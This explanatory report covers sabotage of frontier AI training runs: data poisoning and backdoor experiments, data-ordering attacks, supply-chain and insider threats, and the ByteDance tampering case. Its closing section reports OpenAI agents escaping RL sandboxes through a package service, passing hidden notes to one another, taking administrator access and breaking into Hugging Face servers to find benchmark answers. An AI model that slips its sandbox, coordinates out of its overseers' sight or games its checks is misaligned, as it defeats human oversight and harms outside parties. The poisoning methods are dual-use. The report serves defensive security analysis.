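# Cyberattacks on frontier AI training runs

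## How a frontier model is trained and what it means to attack a training run

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. Its developer creates it in a training run, a continuous process of adjusting the model's weights, which are the billions or trillions of numbers that store what it has learned. A run usually takes weeks or months and uses thousands of specialised chips, most often graphics processing units (GPUs). A rival state could try to sabotage a run in secret, and the 2025 paper *Superintelligence Strategy* based a theory of deterrence on that possibility.

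The expectation that states will attack training runs before they attack models already in use rests on two observations about engineering. A long run offers many points for sabotage, and when a run fails or yields a weak model, its engineers struggle to find out why. These observations are not enough to support the conclusion about states. Even if a run is easy to spoil and hard to debug, a state might gain more by stealing the finished model or by attacking the data centres that serve it to users.

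### From raw data to a finished model

The leading AI companies publish little about how their training runs go, so the best records come from developers of open models. *K2-Horizon* (2026), by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, is one of the most complete. It documents six models from raw data to final tests. The largest, the team's flagship, has about 375 billion weights.

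The team began by gathering web crawls, computer code, mathematics, scientific papers and documents in many languages. It removed duplicates and material that overlapped with the tests it would later use, then cut the rest into tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes. About 10 trillion of the flagship's 15.1 trillion pretraining tokens were synthetic, meaning other models wrote them. The team did not check most of this synthetic text. It did not run the generated code or compare the mathematical solutions with reference answers, because a solution that ends wrongly still contains thousands of useful tokens.

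Pretraining, the long first stage of learning from a huge body of data, came next and took 450,000 steps. After 210,000 steps, the team changed the mixture of data and continued from the existing weights. About every 250 steps, the software saved a checkpoint, a copy of the weights and training state from which a run can restart. A separate monitor checked the loss, the number that training is meant to reduce, every half hour and returned the run to a checkpoint if the loss stayed too high. The run had to go back further than the latest checkpoint 40 times. The largest of these rollbacks discarded 4,217 steps, or about 140 billion tokens of training.

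Training on a further 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen data increased the length of text the flagship could handle at once. The later stages, called post-training, shape a model's behaviour and skills. Much of post-training is now reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, a checking program scores the attempts, and training makes the successful behaviour more likely. Joshua Saxe, formerly the AI security lead at Meta, told the podcast ChinaTalk that developers run thousands of copies of a model in parallel this way for weeks, sometimes months. The K2 Team trained five specialists, for fields such as search and scientific reasoning, and merged their weights into one model before a last round of training on demonstrations. All of this took 13.3 days. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a similar process for a Chinese model with 1.6 trillion weights, except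 that its developers combined the specialists by training a single model to match them.

Developers also evaluate the model during all these stages, because some changes in its performance don't show up in the loss. In *K2-Horizon*, a smaller model scored about 28 percentage points lower at one checkpoint on MMLU-Pro, a test of broad knowledge, with no jump in the loss, and had recovered by the next test.

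### One training step

Pretraining repeats a short operation, called a step, hundreds of thousands of times. Each step starts with a batch of data, about 34 million tokens for the K2 flagship. The model reads the batch and, at every position, assigns a probability to each token that might come next. If it gives the correct token a probability *p*, the loss for that token is −ln *p*. The loss for the step is the average over the batch, which would be zero if the model gave every correct token a probability of 1.

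The flagship model in *K2-Horizon* ended pretraining at a loss of about 0.98, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 38% on the correct token. With a vocabulary of about 250,000 tokens, guessing uniformly at random would give a loss of about 12.4. During one spike, the loss jumped from 0.9 to about 18, so the model briefly did worse than random guessing because it gave high probability to wrong tokens.

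From the loss, the software works backwards through the model to calculate the gradient, the direction and size of the next change to the weights. In its simplest form the update is

new weights = old weights − (learning rate × gradient)

where the learning rate is a small number that keeps any one step from moving the model too far. Real runs use a more elaborate rule that also keeps running averages of past gradients, which is why a checkpoint has to hold more than the weights.

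No single chip could do this in a useful time, or even hold the model. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma et al., 2026) describes how Meta divides the work. Thousands of GPUs together hold one copy of the model, called a replica, and several replicas run side by side on different data. At the end of each step, GPUs that hold the same part of the model in different replicas exchange gradients, combine them and apply the same update. A normal step takes about 20 seconds.

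That exchange requires thousands of chips to stay in step. A gradient is correct only for the weights used to compute it, so a replica that falls behind produces gradients for outdated weights. Most systems therefore make every chip wait for the slowest. *MoFa* (2025), a paper on predicting training speed, points out that one broken GPU can halt the entire job until it restarts from a checkpoint.

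This seems to give attackers a powerful way to stop a run, but engineers have their own reasons to make training less vulnerable to failures. At 100,000 GPUs, where Meta expects a failure every 18 minutes, Salpekar and colleagues calculate that a fully synchronous run would spend only 44% of its time training. Their alternative takes only the affected replica offline while the others continue, which raises the figure to 80%. The same design should make attacks that disable machines less effective.

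It does not protect against wrong numbers that arrive on time. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) warns that one corrupted gradient from one machine can contaminate the update on every other. The harm depends on the size of the error. Averaging gradients over 1,000 replicas divides an error in one of them by 1,000, which makes a small error negligible but still leaves a large one if the original was enormous. Developers also cap the overall size of the gradient, which limits how far one bad step can move the weights, though the step may still be in the wrong direction.

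### Scale and duration

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which appeared in September 2026, shows how large a training run can now be. OpenAI trained it on more than 100,000 GPUs at its Stargate site in Texas, according to Axios's *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, called it the company's first run on more than 100,000 GPUs. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026) mentions plans to bring 400,000 online.

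Many serious runs are much smaller. Microsoft AI (2026) trained its reasoning model MAI-Thinking-1 from scratch. According to Glenn Lockwood's notes on the project, the main stage of pretraining used 8,192 GPUs at one site and 30 trillion tokens. Wan and colleagues report a three-month job at ByteDance on 9,600 GPUs and cite 54 days on 16,384 GPUs for Meta's Llama 3.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the field, estimates from 38 leading language models that training runs have lengthened by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. It expects them to stop lengthening at around nine months, probably by 2027, with a range of 2025 to 2029. Chips and training methods improve so quickly that a developer planning a longer run would do better to start later with newer ones.

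Larger clusters can shorten a training run. GPT-4 originally took 90 to 100 days to train. *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) calculates that by December 2025 the largest data centre could complete 23 runs of that size in a month. A developer worried about sabotage could use that capacity to finish sooner and give an intruder less time. The trend in training times suggests that developers have mostly used it to train bigger models.

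### Theft, tampering and stoppage

Security specialists sort attacks by which of three properties they damage: confidentiality (secrets stay secret), integrity (nobody has altered the system without permission) and availability (the system works when its owner needs it). *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) applies this scheme to AI. Stealing a model's weights breaches confidentiality, planting a hidden behaviour in the model breaches integrity, and knocking a data centre offline breaches availability.

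Theft and sabotage are competing aims, so an intruder who could sabotage a run has a reason to hold off. A state with secret access to a rival's cluster can copy this year's model and, if nobody notices, next year's as well. Sabotage puts that access at risk, because engineers investigate failed runs, and it leaves a worse model to steal.

Banerjee and Aarne divide attacks on integrity by their purpose. Model sabotage makes a model weaker, less reliable or more expensive to run, while model subversion makes it serve the attacker. A subverted model might slant its answers towards one government, write insecure code when given a trigger phrase, or, in the most advanced case, pursue the attacker's interests without any trigger. A saboteur wants the victim's project to do poorly, but a subverter needs it to do well, since a hidden loyalty is worth little in a model that nobody uses.

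Both authors consider sabotage the easier of the two to detect, because routine benchmarks will show that a model is weak. But in a shorter essay, Banerjee grants that some damage could hurt performance in real use without lowering benchmark scores, and that even when scores do drop, the cause may be hard to find.

The line between sabotage and stoppage is less clear. If an intruder adds a fault to the training software that makes every step 10% slower, the finished model is just as good but arrives late. Banerjee and Aarne exclude such bugs and inefficiencies from their analysis, though they think them quite plausible in an intense race between the United States and China. A state that wants delay gains about as much from a slow run as from a weak model, since the developer can often make up lost quality only by training for longer.

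They also argue that market forces already give companies enough reason to protect availability, because a company that has outages loses revenue and customers. This argument fits a service with paying users better than it fits training. A lost week of training wastes expensive chip time and delays a release, which the company will want to avoid, but no customer sees it happen and outsiders may never learn of it.

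### Why the length of a run matters

A training run of a hundred days gives an intruder that long to find a way in, study the system and choose when to attack. If the run lasted a week, the intruder would need to have access before it began.

Engineers also keep changing the code and data during a run because, as Wan and colleagues explain, methods tuned in small tests often perform poorly at full scale. Over three months, ByteDance's platform logged 9,582 manual interruptions for code or data changes across 778,135 training jobs of all sizes. One job on 1,000 GPUs started 28 times in ten days, sometimes after faults and sometimes after deliberate changes. Each legitimate update gives an attacker a chance to pass off a malicious change as routine work.

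A long run also involves more people, and AI models now do some of the work. Axios reports that GPT-6 Astra was OpenAI's first model for which other models played a significant part in supervising the training. Saxe, who worked on security at Meta for four years, told ChinaTalk that the culture around training runs was like that of a graduate-student computer lab, with teams under constant pressure to release. He was speaking after OpenAI models had escaped their training environment and broken into another company, Hugging Face. His account is one insider's impression, but an extra login or an odd change to the code gets little attention in the conditions he describes.

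Finally, damage can persist, because every step starts from the weights the previous step left behind and so carries forward any earlier harmful change. *K2-Horizon* shows how restarting from a recent checkpoint may not fix the problem, although the team treats the episode as ordinary instability. After the loss jumped, the team resumed the run from a checkpoint some 50 steps earlier, and the loss jumped again at nearly the same place. Five of the six attempts that got that far failed there. The run got past that point only when it was restarted from about 3,500 steps back.

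The length of a run also helps the defender. Later training can undo earlier harm, which Banerjee counts among the weaknesses of data poisoning (planting harmful examples in the training data), because poison added during pretraining still has to survive post-training. Saved checkpoints also provide evidence. If someone tampers crudely with the weights, the loss rises sharply compared with the logged record, although Banerjee suspects that developers in a hurry may not look. The amount of evidence depends on how many checkpoints the developer keeps. The K2 Team deleted most of its checkpoints to save space and usually kept one for every 5,000 steps, which would leave an investigator about 90 from a run of 450,000 steps.

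## Corrupting the training data

Outsiders can reach training data more easily than any other part of a run, because much of it comes from the public web. Some people are already trying to corrupt it. *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) describes a campaign, begun in January 2026, that asks website owners to hide links in their pages that lead AI companies' crawlers to an almost endless supply of code with logic errors and other bugs. Nobody has shown that the campaign has harmed a model, and any file from it would have to get past several obstacles to do so.

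### From a public page to the model

Outsiders have the most influence over training data at the first stage, collection, because anyone can publish a page and some trusted sites accept edits from strangers. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens. That would be about 0.27% of Dolma, a large open dataset for training language models.

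Next, the developer's filters discard text that looks like spam, gibberish or poor writing. An outsider has to guess how the filters work, which is why Banerjee and Aarne call pretraining poisoning a "spray and pray" operation. Someone with inside access can read the filtering code and write text that passes. Even without that access, the faulty sorting program has a fair chance of passing, since it looks much like a correct one.

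Deduplication then removes copies, so posting the same file ten thousand times achieves little. The attacker needs many different files, but a language model can easily write them.

The developer decides how much of each kind of data the model trains on. Outsiders do not control this mixture, but an insider could weaken a model without adding any bad documents, for example by cutting the share of mathematics. Such a change might look routine, since the K2 Team changed its own mixture partway through training. An outsider's file could affect that team's synthetic text only indirectly, either as source material or by having already damaged the model that generated the text. But the team did not test the generated code, so it would have missed many of the resulting errors.

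Finally, the training software loads the data in a particular order, which only someone inside can alter.

Banerjee and Aarne cite one case in which planted text supposedly changed how a model behaved. They report that a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put malicious text in public code repositories that DeepSeek later used to train its reasoning model R1, and that this let users bypass the model's safety guardrails. Their source is a write-up that Pliny co-wrote. Users often get past guardrails with clever prompts alone, so proving that the planted text was the cause would require comparing R1 with a copy trained without it, which only DeepSeek could make. Even if the account is right, it describes subversion, and nothing in it suggests that R1 became less capable.

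### What 250 documents can do

Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and other institutions ran what were then the largest pretraining experiments on how much poisoned data an attacker needs. They tried to implant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger phrase. The trigger was meant to make the model write gibberish. Each poisoned document consisted of up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then 400 to 900 random tokens.

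The team trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch, on about 20 tokens per weight. It scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data. For the two smallest models, it also tried half and double that amount of data. It ran each combination three times, training 72 models in all.

The team measured success by perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the loss and corresponds roughly to the number of tokens the model is choosing between at each position. Gibberish has very high perplexity, so the team counted an attack as successful if perplexity rose by more than 50 after the trigger. With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 by the end of training at every model size, even though the largest models had read more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. With 100 poisoned documents, the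 attack failed.

The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the 13-billion-weight model's data. In the 15.1 trillion tokens of the K2 flagship's pretraining, they would make up 0.0000028%, about one token in 36 million. Applying the result to K2 is a large extrapolation, because the poison would be 58 times more dilute than the most dilute that worked in the experiment, and the model is 29 times larger. If the pattern holds, an outsider could put a simple backdoor in a frontier model by planting a few hundred documents in its training data.

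The backdoor might not last. In a second experiment, the team gave an existing model with 6.9 billion weights a trigger that switched its output from English to German. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect. The team did not test whether its backdoors survive realistic post-training, and it calls earlier findings on that point inconclusive. The behaviours in both experiments were also very simple, and a more complex one might take more poisoned documents.

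A backdoor is unlikely to help a state that wants to delay a victim's project, because it is supposed to leave the model working normally for everyone who does not use the trigger. Choosing a common word as the trigger would probably not cause general damage either, because the clean data would contain that word in millions of normal sentences.

### How much poison lowers general capability

Making a model worse overall takes far more poisoned data. Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*, trained GPT-2-sized models (124 million weights) on web text that included 1%, 5% or 20% random tokens. Loss on clean text rose by 0.2% with 5% noise and by about 1% with 20% noise. Even with 20% noise, average accuracy on four text-classification tasks did not fall. Part of the increase in loss arose because the noisy models were trained on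 less real text in the same number of steps.

Their explanation is that random text and real text do not overlap. A language model predicts each token from the ones before it, and a string of nonsense never occurs at the start of a normal sentence. Learning to continue nonsense therefore has little effect on how the model continues normal text.

Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman (2025), in *Scaling Laws Revisited*, offer a formula for the damage:

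loss = *A*/*N*^α + *B*/(*D*^β × *Q*^γ) + *E*

Here *N* is the number of weights, *D* the number of training tokens and *Q* the share of uncorrupted samples. The other symbols are constants fitted to experiments with small models, in which up to half of the samples were corrupted by swapping half the tokens in each for random ones. For ordinary language modelling, β and γ were both about 0.4, so corrupting a tenth of the samples does about as much harm as deleting a tenth of the data. With 10 billion tokens, the formula predicts a loss of 3.60 on clean data and 3.65 with half the samples corrupted. Undoing this small increase would take about twice as much data.

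Does this hold for larger models? Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, give a reason for caution. They trained models of 135 million to 1.3 billion weights on data containing gibberish or unexpected switches into French. The rise in perplexity on clean text approximately followed

relative increase = *C* × ε^*a*

where ε is the poisoned share of the data. Simple theory says that *a* should be 2. Near the best possible weights, a small displacement raises the loss by the square of its size, and the displacement is proportional to ε. Cutting the poison to a tenth would then cut the damage to a hundredth. In the experiments, however, *a* was not a whole number, and both *a* and *C* changed with model size and over the course of training. The authors' proposed explanation involves the limited length of training, but they treat it as a hypothesis.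 Their result means that a developer cannot simply scale up the damage from a small model to predict what the same poison will do to a large one.

Other experiments poisoned models that had already finished pretraining, and the poisoning had little effect on standard benchmark scores. *PoisonForge* (2026) describes attacks that targeted specific tasks by poisoning 1% of the fine-tuning data. Across 12 models and three benchmarks, scores changed by 1 percentage point on average, and 16 of the 36 comparisons showed a slight improvement. *Misinformation Without Triggers* (2026) reports that a model with 9 billion weights lost 4.4 points on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, after training on false information about a capital city, and 8.0 points after training on false information about the spleen. The falsehoods accounted for only 0.3 and 0.2 points of those drops. Truthful training on the same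 subjects caused nearly the same decline, so most of the loss came from the model forgetting other things.

*Layer of Truth* (2025) contradicts this. A model with 3 billion weights did sharply worse on unrelated tests after further training on poisoned text, and only slightly worse after the same amount of clean text. *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"* (2025) reports that models got worse after further training on junk posts from Twitter/X. They skipped steps in their reasoning, and later instruction tuning (training on examples of requests and good answers) repaired only part of the damage.

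This is likely because plausible bad text does more harm than random noise. A model can learn nonsense separately, but junk posts resemble the text it is meant to imitate, so learning from them makes its other output worse. The buggy code from Poison Fountain is closer to junk than to noise. An attacker who copied that approach might do more damage per token than random noise did in the experiments, though none of them measured how much.

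### Changing the order of the data

An attacker who can control the loading of the data does not need to add anything. Training relies on each batch being a roughly random sample, and Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, showed what can happen when it isn't. After one pass through the batches, the weights are approximately

final weights = initial weights − η Σ *g*ⱼ + η² Σⱼ Σₖ₍ₖ<ⱼ₎ *H*ⱼ*g*ₖ

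where η is the learning rate, *g*ⱼ is the gradient on batch *j*, and *H*ⱼ describes how that gradient changes as the weights move. The first sum is the same whatever the order. The second depends on which batches come before others, so an attacker can choose an order in which these small terms add up to something harmful.

As a shortcut, the team's attack code trained a small model of its own during the first pass through the data, used it to rank the examples by difficulty, and then fed them to the target model in a skewed order, such as easiest first. On CIFAR-10, a set of images in ten classes, accuracy fell from about 90% to around 30% or less when the attack rearranged individual images across batches. Rearranging whole batches reduced it only to about 78%. Even one badly ordered pass, the tenth of 100, had effects that lasted for more than 90 further passes. The team also implanted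 backdoors using only unaltered images, by choosing ones whose gradients resembled those of poisoned images.

The method worked less reliably on text. On a news-classification task, reordering whole batches had almost no effect, but rearranging individual articles cut accuracy from about 91% to between 57% and 89%, depending on the pattern.

Pretraining a frontier model also differs considerably from these experiments. The model usually reads most of the text only once, so an attacker could not use a first pass to rank the data and would need to see it in advance. A K2-sized batch of 34 million tokens could hold about 20,000 documents of the length that Souly and colleagues used, which tends to average out differences between batches unless the attacker sorts the whole collection. Bunching poisoned samples together can also make an attack less efficient. When Souly and colleagues packed more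 of them into each batch in later experiments, the model needed more poisoned samples in total to learn the backdoor, perhaps because the number of separate updates matters.

All ordering attacks require access to the storage system, the operating system or the data-loading software. Developers can defend against these attacks with fairly little effort by recording the random seed and the order of the batches, then checking that the order matches the seed. Shumailov and colleagues recommend that developers be able to show where the randomness came from.

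### Post-training data and the limits of filtering

Post-training uses much less data than pretraining, and most of it is private. Banerjee and Aarne think an attacker usually needs an insider to reach it. One exception is when a company trains on users' ratings, because outsiders can prompt the model to give bad answers and then give those answers a thumbs up. They also suspect that companies check post-training data less carefully because they worry more about data from the public web, though this is a guess, since companies keep these practices secret. An intruder with access could also study the filters and write examples that get past them.

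In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence that filters can fail. They instructed a "teacher" model to love a particular target, such as the United Kingdom, and to answer everyday requests concisely. They then deleted every answer that mentioned the target or showed any detectable fondness for it. The remaining answers looked short and harmless, such as a temperature conversion. Other models trained on these answers developed the same preference, even when they came from a different company than the teacher.

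The team tried 11 defences on the data. In one, a language model searched for poisoned examples. It was given the target and an exact description of the attack, but it removed at most 5.8% of them. In another, a different model paraphrased every answer. When asked for its favourites after training on the pro-UK data, GPT-4.1 named the UK 50% of the time under a control defence that only deleted a random tenth of the examples, and 44% of the time after paraphrasing. Paraphrasing helped more for a smaller model with a preference for Ronald Reagan, reducing the rate from 78% to 24%. The team's filters were not simply bad, since they caught several older attacks almost perfectly.

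If one model's preferences can pass through filtered text into another, a developer that buys or generates synthetic training data made by a compromised model may import that model's flaws. The team transferred opinions but did not test whether poor coding or reasoning would spread the same way. It also left out reinforcement learning and did not test whether human reviewers would notice something odd.

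The attack also needs far more poisoned data than a simple backdoor. By default, every example in the dataset came from the biased teacher. When Draganov and colleagues diluted the data, success depended on the poisoned share, so 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 out of 10,000. Souly and colleagues had found that when fine-tuning a model to obey harmful requests after a trigger, success depended instead on the number of poisoned examples, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. A plausible explanation is that clean data counteracts a change in general preferences but doesn't contradict a rare trigger. A general loss of skill seems more like a change in preferences, which would make it harder to cause with a few examples.

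### What the defences miss

Provenance records show where each piece of data came from and what happened to it afterwards. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) proposes that companies track everything that goes into training in records nobody can secretly alter. This would expose an insider who added or changed files, and it would let investigators find and remove everything from a bad source. It would not help with a web page that was already poisoned when the crawler found it, because the record would correctly show the file as unchanged. According to the note, frontier companies probably rely on auditing the finished model at present, and neither track data this way nor do enough to stop someone swapping in different weights.

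Filters work best against text that looks strange. They are weaker against code with a subtle error, and weaker still when the attacker can test examples against them. Forethought therefore suggests limiting who knows how the filters work. Stricter filtering throws away good data along with the bad.

Developers can also train a small model on a new dataset and compare it with one trained on data they trust. This should catch a source that does serious general damage, but it is a poor way to find backdoors, because a tester who doesn't know the trigger will see normal behaviour. The sample may also contain too little of the poison. If an attacker planted 250 documents and the test used 1% of the data, the sample would include two or three of them, and even 100 were too few in the experiments by Souly and colleagues. Even for general damage, a reassuring result at small scale does not guarantee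 a good result at full scale, because of the changing exponents reported by Halder and colleagues.

### Is poisoned data a good way to cause delay?

Corrupting training data is easy to start. A state could publish bad text on thousands of ordinary-looking websites without breaking into anything, and this may be legal. But the state would not know which text survived filtering or which models were trained on it. It would also be corrupting web data that its own companies use, although it could give them a list of what to remove.

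Scale is a bigger obstacle. To make up 1% of the K2 flagship's pretraining data, an attacker would need to get about 150 billion tokens through the filters, or some 90 million documents as long as those in Souly and colleagues' experiment. If the formula from Subramanyam and colleagues holds at that scale, this would do as much damage as losing 1% of the data, or about 4,500 training steps. That is little more than the K2 Team lost to ordinary instability in its largest rollback. More harmful text might do several times as much damage per token, but the attacker would still need an enormous amount of it to delay the run by weeks.

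Post-training is an easier target for someone with inside access, since a few thousand examples can be a large share of the data. It is also quicker to repeat. The K2 Team finished it in about two weeks, so a developer that discovered the bad data could discard it and redo the stage in about the same time. The delay would be much longer if the developer could not tell what was wrong and kept reusing the same data.

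A backdoor could also cause delay if the developer found it, or the attacker revealed it, shortly before release. The developer might then hold back a capable model while it looked for other backdoors. A less cautious developer, or one in a close race, might release the model anyway.

Poisoning training data from outside the developer takes few resources but may not work. A state might try it alongside other operations, but it is a poor choice for delaying a particular run by a particular date. An attacker with inside access can get more predictable results by directly changing the data mixture, the order of the data or the post-training examples. However, that attacker could probably tamper with the training software too.

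## Software, credentials and insiders as ways into a run

The code that defines a model is a small part of the software behind a training run. The run also needs third-party libraries, a scheduler that assigns work to machines, programs that carry gradients between chips, storage for checkpoints and a database of results. Intruders can reach these through a software flaw or with a stolen password, and some employees already have access through their jobs.

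A single stolen credential can give an attacker access to several of these systems, because they are connected. In *Becoming the trainer*, Hawkins describes break-ins that IBM's X-Force Red team staged for clients on commercial machine-learning platforms. In one, the team used a data scientist's login to open a notebook of training code, which contained another server's password in plain text. In another, one access token let the team change code that an automated system then fetched and ran. A frontier developer ought to be more careful than this, but until July 2026 many of OpenAI's research workloads shared one credential for the service that supplied their software packages, according to the company's technical report on that month's Hugging Face incident.

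### What tampering could do at each layer

Outside libraries give an attacker the widest reach, since thousands of organisations install the same package. In late 2022, someone uploaded a malicious package called torchtriton to the main public index of Python software. It had the same name as a component of PyTorch, a popular framework for training models. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) explains that the installer preferred the public copy, so people who installed PyTorch's test version could get the malicious file. The paper also describes flaws in the build system of TensorFlow, another framework, that would have let an attacker publish a malicious release under the genuine name.

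Model files can carry malware too. Those in the Pickle format can run code as soon as someone loads them. In early 2024, researchers found more than 100 malicious models on Hugging Face, a public platform for sharing models and datasets. Smith and Ingram note that others were still turning up in early 2025. In May 2026, a fake OpenAI repository reached the top of the platform's trending list and spread a program that steals credentials. CipherWatch's *Fake OpenAI Repository on Hugging Face Reached #1 Trending* (2026) puts the number of affected users at 244,000, a figure that is hard to check. The repository fetched the harmful program from elsewhere only when someone ran it, so a scan of the repository's files would have missed it.

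Torchtriton and the fake repository collected private data, and neither is known to have damaged a training run. But malicious code that can read passwords can usually also change the run's calculations. A malicious library could crash the run, slow it down or quietly make its arithmetic less accurate. Developers can compare installed files with a list of approved versions, though this fails if the approved version was already malicious.

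The training code sets the learning rate, the order of the data and how the loss is calculated. A change that crashes the run produces an error message that engineers can investigate at once, but one that sets the learning rate slightly too high or too low produces no error and may weaken the model. The change history should show who made the change, if the machines run only code from the official repository.

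An intruder who controls the job scheduler can mainly cause delay. They could cancel the job or assign part of it to slow machines, which would hold up all the others but leave the weights unharmed. This sabotage is fairly easy to trace, because timing records for each machine would show which ones were slow. The greater danger is that a scheduler's administrator can often start new programs on every machine in the cluster.

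Chips exchange gradients through a communication library. The run stalls if that library stalls, but if the library changes the gradients, the run continues and the model may get worse. Replicas should have identical weights after each update, so comparing checksums of those weights will reveal an error that affects only some replicas. It won't reveal an error that gives every replica the same wrong total. To find that, engineers would have to add up some of the gradients separately.

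Someone with access to checkpoint storage could delete the recent copies. The run would continue normally until its next crash, when it would have to restart from whatever older copy survived. Altering a checkpoint would damage the model when the run next restarted from it. Subtle changes might not show up in the loss, so the reliable way to detect them is to compare the file's cryptographic hash with the one recorded when the software saved it.

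Experiment-tracking software stores the settings, losses and test scores of past runs. Changing these records has no direct effect on a run in progress, but it can mislead the people in charge of it. Developers choose the settings for a large run from the results of many small ones, so false results could lead them to waste months on a poor design. They would also mislead anyone who later tried to find out what had gone wrong. A second copy of the records that research staff cannot edit would expose the changes.

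### The ByteDance case

The best-known accusation of sabotage inside an AI company is against Tian Keyu, a doctoral student who was an intern at ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. ByteDance dismissed him in August 2024 and later sued him. According to TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024), the company alleges he tampered with the code of a model-training project in June and July because he was unhappy with how it allocated resources. ByteDance asked for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) in damages, 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology.

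The story became public that October, when rumours spread on Chinese social media that an intern had seriously damaged ByteDance's large language model. ByteDance responded that it had dismissed someone in August for "maliciously interfering" with a project, as Chen reported in *ByteDance seeks US$1.1 million damages*. The company denied that the losses involved thousands of GPUs or millions of dollars and called such claims "seriously exaggerated", according to Firstpost.

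Accounts also differ on what Tian allegedly attacked. The Star's *ByteDance seeks US$1.1mil damages from intern in AI breach case, report says* (2024), which carries a Reuters story, describes a deliberate attack on the infrastructure for training ByteDance's large language model. ByteDance says the interference affected a research project in its commercialisation technology team, but not official projects or other business. Tian's best-known work at the company was on image generation, not language models. Shenzhen Daily's *Ex-intern sued by ByteDance wins top AI paper award* (2024) reports that a paper he co-wrote on the subject, which ByteDance's commercial department published with Peking University, won an award at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, soon after the lawsuit became public.

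The company dismissed Tian one to three months after the first alleged tampering, according to its own dates. In its reported statements, the company did not say when engineers first noticed a problem or how they traced it to Tian, so it is unclear how much of that time they spent looking for the cause. The Haidian District People's Court in Beijing accepted the case, but no verdict appears to be public, and the allegations remain unproven.

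The $1.1 million claimed in damages gives a rough idea of the scale of the loss. If a GPU costs $2 an hour to rent, that would pay for 1,000 GPUs for about 23 days. A loss of that size would be serious for a research team but small for a company training a frontier model. If the allegations are true, though, one junior employee with legitimate access caused it without help from a state.

### Reinforcement learning brings untrusted code inside

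During reinforcement learning, thousands of copies of a model write and execute code, install software packages and browse the web. Developers put each copy in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer that limits what its code can reach. But sandboxes still need some outside services, such as a source of software packages, and many sandboxes often share the same ones. A flaw in one shared service can open a path between thousands of sandboxes.

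Outsiders can attack a training run by getting a malicious package or web page into a sandbox, where the model may run code from it. An insider could also alter the program that checks the model's answers. If the altered program accepted wrong answers, training would reinforce them, and the model would get worse at those tasks while its recorded scores went up. Testing the model with a separate checking program would reveal that the scores were inflated.

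### How OpenAI's models reached Hugging Face

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models escaped through a shared service of this kind, with no outside attacker directing them. The break-in happened during cybersecurity tests, but OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces its origins to reinforcement learning runs that spring.

On 8 May, an agent (a copy of a model working on a task with tools) received a spreadsheet task that required files it could not reach without internet access. It tried to get out through Artifactory, the service that supplied packages to the sandboxes. The attempt failed but left a file behind. Four days later, another agent left a note there asking for a missing file. Other agents found such notes and added their own, so agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart were communicating through the package service. By 26 May, agents had used a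 flaw in the service to reach the internet.

OpenAI missed several chances to stop this. One of its teams saw some of the messages and the forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who later handled the response did not know how significant these signs were. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious network activity, which staff traced to a cybersecurity test. They advised that it did not have to stop. By then, agents had administrator access to the package service, and on 4 July they used it so heavily that it went down. Engineers found the unauthorised accounts, rebuilt the service and removed the shared credential. The tests resumed on 7 July, and the next day agents got back onto the internet through a different flaw.

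The agents were trying to do well on ExploitGym, a test in which a model has to find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks. Some agents that were stuck guessed that Hugging Face might have the answers. Between 10 and 13 July, they used credentials that other people had left exposed online, along with flaws in the platform, to run code on 41 of its servers. Most already had the right answer but wrongly expected OpenAI's checking program to require more. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, investigated independently and counted about 1,200 agents on the message board and about 700 in the attack (Jackson and Ford, 2026, *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*).

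The agents' actions inside OpenAI matter more for sabotage. On 9 July, they began trying to replace a trusted software image in the package service with one they controlled. They succeeded, so any test machine that requested the trusted image could have run theirs, although OpenAI found no evidence that one did. On 19 July, agents became administrators of a research cluster. An alert that day led the company to begin stopping the tests, three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the break-in. OpenAI connected the two events on 20 July. The cluster supported the virtual machines in which models worked, so controlling it was not the same as controlling a pretraining run.

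The lapses in isolation may also have affected what the model learned. OpenAI later reviewed a training run that contributed to the main model behind the attack, and found that agents had increasingly searched for hidden files, tested the limits of their tools and shared data with one another. Training reinforced some of this behaviour. A saboteur could deliberately cause the same problem by leaving a gap in the sandbox, so that the model learned to find answers instead of working them out. OpenAI eventually locked away the model's weights and stopped training it and the models derived from it.

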